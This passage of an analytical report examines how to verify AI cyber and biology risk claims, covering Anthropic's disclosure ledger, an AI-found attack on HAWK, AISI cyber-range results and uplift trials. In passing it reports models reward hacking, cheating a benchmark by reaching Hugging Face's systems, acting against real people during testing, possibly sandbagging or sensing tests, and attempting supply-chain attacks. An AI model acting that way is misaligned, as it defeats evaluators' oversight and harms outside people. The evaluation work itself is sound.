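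Patches are also slow to arrive. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22. More than five months later, the 629 patches would cover only 39% of them, even if every patch was for a flaw reported by that date. (This is a rough ceiling, because the May total may include some of the duplicates.) The reports may have been poor, the flaws minor or the maintainers overwhelmed, and readers can't tell which from the totals. It would help if Anthropic published how many of each month's reports maintainers had fixed, rejected or not yet answered.

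The ledger doesn't name the project or the type of bug until the disclosure window closes. Until then, outsiders can't check a patch against Anthropic's report and have to rely on Anthropic's claim that the patch fixes one of its findings.

The third sign is an entry in a public catalogue. By November 2, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, and some findings had both. Outsiders can look these up without relying on Anthropic's website, but the totals are a poor measure of how many flaws were found. One finding in FreeBSD has two CVEs, and one advisory for FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, covers three findings. An entry can also appear before the patch. The dashboard lists an entry only after the disclosure window has closed and the issuing body has published it, so it listed fewer than 100 of the 230 CVEs.

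Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* normally sets a 90-day disclosure window for flaws that the company reports in 2026. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, the window is 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. If a patch comes out sooner, Anthropic aims to share some details then, but it generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical account. It may also grant a 14-day extension to a maintainer who is making progress. Shorter windows will let outsiders check claims earlier but give maintainers less time to protect their users.

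A deadline helps only if the developer keeps to it, and outsiders can check whether it does even while the records are sealed. About three weeks after the ledger opened, Garrity identified ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed. The ledger showed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. It also lacked CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw from the April launch, though that flaw is now on the dashboard.

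### The attack on HAWK

Experts can check some security claims at once because publishing the evidence endangers nobody. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message and that nobody changed it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard that would withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the nine. Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so Anthropic could release everything an attacker would need.

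HAWK's secret key is a small matrix, B. The key's owner computes the public key, Q, by multiplying B by a transformed copy of itself (Q = B\*B, where B\* is the conjugate transpose). Anyone who finds a matrix that gives the same Q can forge the owner's signature. Finding such a matrix should be infeasible, but anyone who has a candidate can check it with a single multiplication.

The keys correspond to lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could halve the scheme's security in bits, but they had no way to find such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to do so, and Straznickas and Weis (2026) proved in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that it works. The attacker uses the public key to build another lattice, looks for its shortest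 vectors, obtains the symmetry from one of them, and then recovers a working key by van Gent and Pulles's method.

The search for short vectors takes most of the computation, which grows exponentially with the dimension. For HAWK-512, one of the versions meant for real use, the designers assumed an attacker would need to work in blocks of 452 dimensions, but the new attack needs only 257. This reduces the estimated number of basic operations from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

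Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers had published as a target for codebreakers, and recovered two secret keys. They also released the program, which has an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores (The Hacker News, 2026). After recovering a key, the program signs a message with it and checks that HAWK's official software accepts the signature. It also works on newly generated keys, so a skeptic can try it on a key that Anthropic has never seen. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512, so for the larger versions experts have to rely on the proof and the estimates of how much computing the attack would take, both of which are public.

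Anthropic gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, and they confirmed it and withdrew the scheme on July 29. They said that obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive. A cryptographer without that head start independently confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security vendor that summarized the discussion on NIST's mailing list. On July 30, the public archive for cryptography papers received *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), which weakens HAWK by a different method, though by less.

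The program can't verify Anthropic's account of how the attack was found, because it would run just as well if a person had found it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Only Anthropic's records could confirm this. Experts also disagree with the most dramatic reading of the result. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent said that only one modest step had been missing, and the HAWK designer Léo Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, though both were impressed by the model's contribution.

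Open evidence also makes it easier to show that a claim is wrong. On June 25, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described a far more damaging attack, which would need an amount of computation that grows only polynomially with the size of the key. The attack depended on four unproven assumptions, and the paper did not claim that HAWK was broken. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) recounts building much of the attack with AI help in about two days. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 at size 16. The 51 failures are weak evidence, because even at the size 8 success rate, 51 tries would usually all fail. Stronger evidence came from a quantity tied to the number of tries the attack needs, which rose about 360-fold when the size doubled. The estimate in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* implied roughly an eightfold rise.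 Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions and published the refutation on July 5, ten days after the original paper.

Claims are much harder to check when nobody can run the attack. On the same day as the HAWK result, Anthropic announced a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. An attacker would need to have about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, so Anthropic could test only parts of the method and estimate the rest. Mythos Preview found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

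## Controlled tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack

A controlled test can show how often a model fails and how it compares with other models, because the testers choose the target, set the same conditions for every model and count every attempt. Even a well-documented record of the flaws a model has found doesn't show either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It uses short exercises that each test a single skill, and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

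### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. It gets some tools and a limited number of tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and average the results.

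AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. Recent models get five runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each at the two lower levels and 50 million at the two upper ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

An average success rate of 73% could mean that the model solves about three quarters of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. It could also mean that the model solves every task about three times in four, in which case an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed at all of them. Results for each task would show which is closer to the truth.

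### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Real intrusions involve many steps on many machines, so testers let models attempt them safely in a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with four subnets and about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Testers limit each run to 100 million tokens and record how many steps the model completes.

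In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. For the overall average to be 22, Mythos Preview's seven incomplete runs must have averaged about 18 steps, so most of its lead came from the three complete runs.

In April, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that the model is weak at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the range before reaching the industrial part.

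AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Anthropic had also given the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The April score was therefore already out of date for the model those partners could use, although the model's name was the same.

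OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Zero Energy and the newest results

Both ranges were small and poorly defended, and AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

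On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

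Many headlines used the fastest run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That was the best of 12 runs, so the median is a better guide to what an attacker would spend. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares building a test with passing it. The comparison does not show how long a human attacker would take.

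Because of an error in AISI's setup, the models started with more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an intruder who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a fairly well-secured network from inside, but weak evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

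AISI also reported that both Astra models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before. It considers the results support for OpenAI's Critical rating. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Until then, outsiders had relied mainly on OpenAI's own account of this ability. AISI's support is more independent, although OpenAI had to supply the models with their cyber safeguards off.

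On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared models from two other companies on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and neither finished the institute's hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it. Its predecessor was "significantly below" the leading models in July, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the institute and the American government's testing center.

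As of December 2026, OpenAI's best models reliably finish the hardest range that AISI has described, and the best open-weight model is level with Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June. Moonshot released the open model's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5, which is consistent with AISI's July estimate that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking.

### What ten runs can show

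Ten or twelve runs is a small sample, and an exact 95% interval gives a sense of how much luck may have affected the number completed. For three successes in ten runs, the lower end is the true success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

| Model | Range | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
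|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded at The Last Ones in six of 10 runs and the April checkpoint in three of 10, but this is too few runs to establish that the newer one is twice as good. If both had the same true success rate, nine successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At 100 million tokens per run,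 those 80 runs could use eight billion tokens, which helps explain why samples are small.

The Cooling Tower results add some evidence. If the April checkpoint also had ten runs there, the gap between its zero completions and the newer checkpoint's three would arise by chance about 21% of the time. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since it did better on both ranges, but the completion counts can't establish that it is better or by how much.

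One complete run is enough to show that a model *can* finish the attack, if the testers have checked that the run was genuine. If an attacker can start again after a failure, a success rate of 30% means an average of about 3.3 runs per success. With the interval of 7–65%, the average could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 15 runs, so three successes in ten runs are a poor basis for estimating what an attack would cost.

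GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none, a difference too large to be luck unless Sol had only one or two runs. The two Astra models have almost the same interval and differ only in time and cost. All these figures account only for chance variation between runs on a single network. A model that always defeats Zero Energy might usually fail on a network with a different layout, and another hundred runs on Zero Energy would not reveal that.

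### Model, harness and budget

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to attack a network. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model acts during a test. A harness that saves the model's progress and retries failed commands may let it finish an attack it would not finish in a simpler one. Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to get a model's best performance.

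OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, sorts the claims that testers make into three kinds, each of which needs a different harness:

- *Capability.* To show what a model can do, testers should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have. They should report the cost and explain why the setup is a fair stand-in for real use.
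- *Comparison.* To show that one model beats another, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. They can use one harness for every model, or a fixed set chosen in advance.
- *Safeguards.* To show that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker they have in mind, including any harness that such an attacker would build.

A result that supports one of these claims may not support another. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It designed this measure to compare models, so it uses a small set of standard harnesses, and it retested the models when it changed its tasks and testing software. A standard harness makes the comparison fair, but if it lacks a feature that a particular model needs, the score understates what that model can do. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber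 ranges when the harness used compaction, which condenses a long session so that the important details stay available to the model.

The token budget can affect performance as much as the choice of model. When AISI raised the limit on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the upper limit. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. That gain of about six steps matches Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 at the full budget. Someone who compared Opus 4.6 at the larger budget with a better model at the smaller one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

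The larger budget takes more money but no extra skill. Each tenfold increase in the budget has added about the same number of completed steps. If that held beyond the tested range, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to average 22 steps. Such an extrapolation is unreliable, but it shows why a score that is still rising at the budget limit is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI similarly described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", noting that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

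Models and harnesses often change at the same time. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes some capture-the-flag tasks that were very difficult even for technically trained people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. People with no hacking expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model run commands on a computer. Over that period, the models improved and the harness changed from a chat window to an agent. The comparison is a fair measure of what a novice can now do, but it can't show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the harness.

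Strong elicitation can also exaggerate a model's success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever harness did best. This suits a claim about capability, but when there are few runs, the best result is partly luck. If three harnesses each had a true success rate of 30% and were run ten times, the highest measured rate would average about 42%. Testers can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of runs and measuring its success rate on another.

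OpenAI asks outside testers to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, and advises them on how to get the best performance. It argues, rightly, that a stripped-down interface would make the models look weaker and safer than they are. But good scores also help OpenAI sell its models, and a tester who follows its advice but has none for a competitor's models can't compare the two fairly.

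### Scores that mislead

Even with a well-chosen harness, faults in a test can make the score misleadingly high or low.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work, inflates the model's measured ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers looked at the runs that automatic scoring had accepted as successful, they found that some had used shortcuts. Without those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

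Shortcuts are harder to tell from solutions in hacking tests, because the task is to find an unintended way in. A model that breaks into the scoring program has shown skill, though not at the task its testers meant to measure. According to *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem* (Kervin, 2026), the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's systems in July were trying to cheat on a benchmark. A tester would have to throw out any score obtained that way, even though the behavior was more alarming than solving the task as intended. Zero Energy has no planted route, so testers can't settle such questions with a list of expected steps and have to read what the model did.

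Contamination also raises scores. It occurs when a task or its answer was in the training data, or when the model can find it online during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can recite details of a task before it starts, but its playbook gives no case where this effect was measured. Contamination is less likely for Zero Energy, because it was new, AISI had planted no solution that could leak, and the models had no internet access. Removing internet access also made the test less realistic, since real attackers have it. AISI had tightened its internet controls after an August incident in which agents under test acted against real people, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

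Refusals lower a model's score, but a model that refuses to hack may still be able to, and an attacker who gets past its safeguards will have its full ability. Testers can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy, or report how many runs ended in a refusal. Results from a version without safeguards don't show what the public could get from the released model, which depends on how well the safeguards hold.

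Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. A missing file or an unreliable tool can make a task impossible, while an answer left in the code's history makes it trivial. The setup error in Zero Energy made the range easier. In Cooling Tower, the industrial section did not affect the April result because the model never reached it. AISI disclosed both faults, which the completion counts do not show.

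Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. Apollo Research, a safety lab, looked for it in GPT-5.5 in a situation where the model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on another task, showing no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in comparison samples without the incentive to underperform.

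The contrast suggests that the story about consequences made the model suspicious, yet the test needs that story. A model that thinks its honesty is being tested may behave well for that reason, which could explain the near-perfect scores in the 52% of cases where the model voiced suspicion. The other 48% offer some reassurance, but only if the model writes down its suspicions when it has them. Apollo could make this check because OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning. The method may work less well on GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning OpenAI has described as substantially harder to monitor.

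In most hacking tests, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is a reason to doubt a model's failures but not its successes. A model may deliberately fail to break into a network, but it can't submit a secret stored there without having reached it.

A test can also become too easy to be informative, which researchers call saturation. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend. The Decoder reported that they solved so much of the test suite that AISI could no longer measure their abilities precisely. It was unclear whether the pace had changed or the two models were a one-time jump. Epoch AI's index, which combines several benchmarks, is one way around saturation. Zero Energy began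 to saturate on its first use. It can still separate strong models by time and cost, and it separates both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't show how much harder a network would have to be for GPT-6.2 Astra to fail.

### From simulated networks to defended ones

The ranges that AISI used in April had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the scoring did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

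Zero Energy closed part of this gap because it had automated security controls, but it had no security team watching and responding. The results therefore don't show whether the models could escape detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. Its size makes an attack easier because there is less to search through, but the lack of users makes it harder because there is no employee to trick into giving away a password.

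According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization today. It also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. Results from the range can inform this judgment but can't test it. The judgment depends on how similar those networks are to Zero Energy, which the NCSC is in a better position to know than most outsiders.

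Some testers have moved from simulated networks to real products. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, the targets are current, widely used systems with their normal defenses, and every run has the same starting configuration and objective. Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty beforehand and adjusts the estimate afterwards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. Its successful runs also cost much less, assuming the same price per token for both models. But it solved none of the seven challenges in the top tier, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

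Those failures don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-6 Astra built working exploits for a browser and an operating system kernel. Experts led OpenAI's tests, and the targets and setups were different. Outsiders will be able to check Irregular's successes one by one as the software's makers publish fixes.

AISI has also tested models on a real system, a staging copy of its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for configuration errors, and found and fixed several real problems. People directed the search and no one was defending the system, so the exercise measures how useful the models are to a security team more than what they could do alone.

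Tests with an active defender are rare. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes cyber ranges in which an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup, and in several military-style configurations the defender stopped every attack. Alias Robotics sells defensive software and built the defender, so its figures need an outside check. The results also vary so widely that the details of the defense must matter a great deal.

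AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. The NCSC expects that attacks like those on Zero Energy would probably be detectable, but defenders would still have to act in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours and its median run more than 15, so a team that noticed the intruder within the first few hours could have interrupted every successful attack. AISI has not yet published a test with such a team.

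## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

The hacking tests run by AISI and others measure what a model can do by itself. Many claims about misuse are about what a person could do with a model's help, such as the claim that someone with no training in biology could now make a dangerous virus. A model's test scores are a poor guide to whether such claims are true. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That score can overstate the risk, because a novice may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one. It can also understate the risk, because a user can question several models for hours, while most biology benchmarks allow only one reply.

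An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

In a good trial, the organizers assign people to the two groups at random. If people could choose, the most skilled might all pick the model, and the comparison would partly measure their skill. The control group can use the ordinary internet, because the trial is meant to measure what a model adds to the search engines, textbooks and videos that anyone can already use. The organizers also choose the main outcome in advance, so that they can't test many outcomes and report whichever one differs by luck. Even if the model has no effect, a trial with 20 unrelated measures has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant"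 difference at the usual 5% threshold. The people who score the results don't know which group each result came from, but the participants know which group they are in because they can tell whether they have a chatbot.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of the participants, 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus.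 The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Hong and colleagues took unusual care to make their trial checkable. They registered the design in advance, and an independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a public source of random numbers from NIST, so that others could audit the draw. Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial had ended, but they didn't yet know who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, partly funded the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

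Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group and 55% of the control group succeeded. That gap just misses the usual cutoff for statistical significance, even on a test for differences only in the models' favor. The gap passes the cutoff if we count only people who attended nearly every session, but dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable.

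The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these results are not independent, because the same people did the steps in sequence. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall result as a positive trend that is not statistically significant, which seems fair.

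### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found a much larger effect on written and coding tasks. In the study, 57 novices attempted difficult problems from eight sets of questions and exercises relevant to biological weapons. Ten people without a science background worked through many questions over two months, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them did one long task under one of the two conditions.

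Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Its 95% interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts tried. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts without models and 5% for novices without them. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. On one long virology exercise, the models made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper, but they also accidentally left out part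 of the instructions.

About 90% of the participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. That is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than a count of the models' refusals would be.

### Why the two results differ

Better models can't explain the larger effect in the computer study. Participants in both studies could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and only 11% of those in the computer study used Opus 4, which came out halfway through that study.

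The two studies measured success very differently. The laboratory trial counted someone who finished two of the three core tasks as a failure, just like someone who finished none. The computer study counted each correct answer, so Zhang and colleagues had far more data than the laboratory trial, whose main result depends on nine people.

The other obvious difference is the physical work. Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by doing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But the models' advice was also often wrong. In November, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported a new analysis of the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a step in assembling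 DNA that people can work out entirely on a computer.

Under the original scoring, 56 people in the model group got this step right, and 12 of them went on to assemble the DNA. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. The success rate for the physical part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), which would mean that fewer people failed for lack of hands-on skill than the original scoring suggested.

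According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect, though correct advice on one step doesn't guarantee that novices would complete the others.

### Trials on hacking

AISI commissioned a similar trial on hacking from the research institute RAND. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues randomly gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants attempted three attacks, each with several stages. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most differences in completion between the two groups were not statistically significant.

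On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five points for people with technical skills. If half the participants were novices, there were about 40 in each group. A difference between groups of that size has a margin of error of around 20 points, so the 18-point gain could be luck. Data from a competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite pattern. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that AI helped experienced teams considerably and weaker teams less. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the 120 that used it may have differed from the other 958 in many ways.

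In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together. The laboratory trial used models with their filters off, so it comes closer to measuring the models alone.

The hacking trial came out on May 28, 2026. Four weeks later, RAND reported that Claude Code could now solve the same challenges for a total of less than $20, using prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The researchers ran this test themselves, with no novices and no control group, so it was not an uplift trial. But when a model can do nearly the whole job, the user's skill matters much less, and testing the model alone gives a good idea of what a novice could do. Biology is different for now, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

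### What a null result can rule out

The laboratory trial leaves open whether models help people. In its main result, the model group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The model group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models seriously hindering people, making no difference, or more than doubling their chance of success.

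Before the trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the model group would finish, a gain of 15 percentage points or a ratio of about 2.25. The result is good evidence against a 15-point gain but not against a ratio of 2.25, because far fewer people finished than predicted. Someone worried about rare attacks may care more about the ratio, since doubling a small number of capable attackers could still be a disaster.

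Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the control group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory trials that were much smaller, with eight and ten participants. Finding no effect in a trial of that size is very weak evidence that the model doesn't help. Using an easier task, or one with more stages to score, may cost less than recruiting hundreds more participants.

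A large trial also takes longer than a model stays current. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. METR acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

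Another approach is to compare two models directly. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A chain of such comparisons could keep estimates current without repeating the whole trial, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with the internet alone. The pilot also didn't involve attacks, so the method still needs to be tested on security tasks.

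### Decisions about safeguards

Developers have used much smaller trials to make decisions. Anthropic tested how well novices could plan to acquire a biological weapon, and the results contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang and colleagues. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* classes these ratios as descriptive statistics. Without a margin of error, they can't establish that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the control group's score, because a plan that scores 2.5 times as high as a very poor one may still be poor.

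The April card for Mythos Preview raises the same problem. *Section 2*, a summary of the card's biology results, gives average scores on a virology planning task that range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. But plans made with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. A reader could cite this trial to show either that the model helps a great deal or that the plans would not work. Which finding matters for safeguards depends on the developer's threshold.

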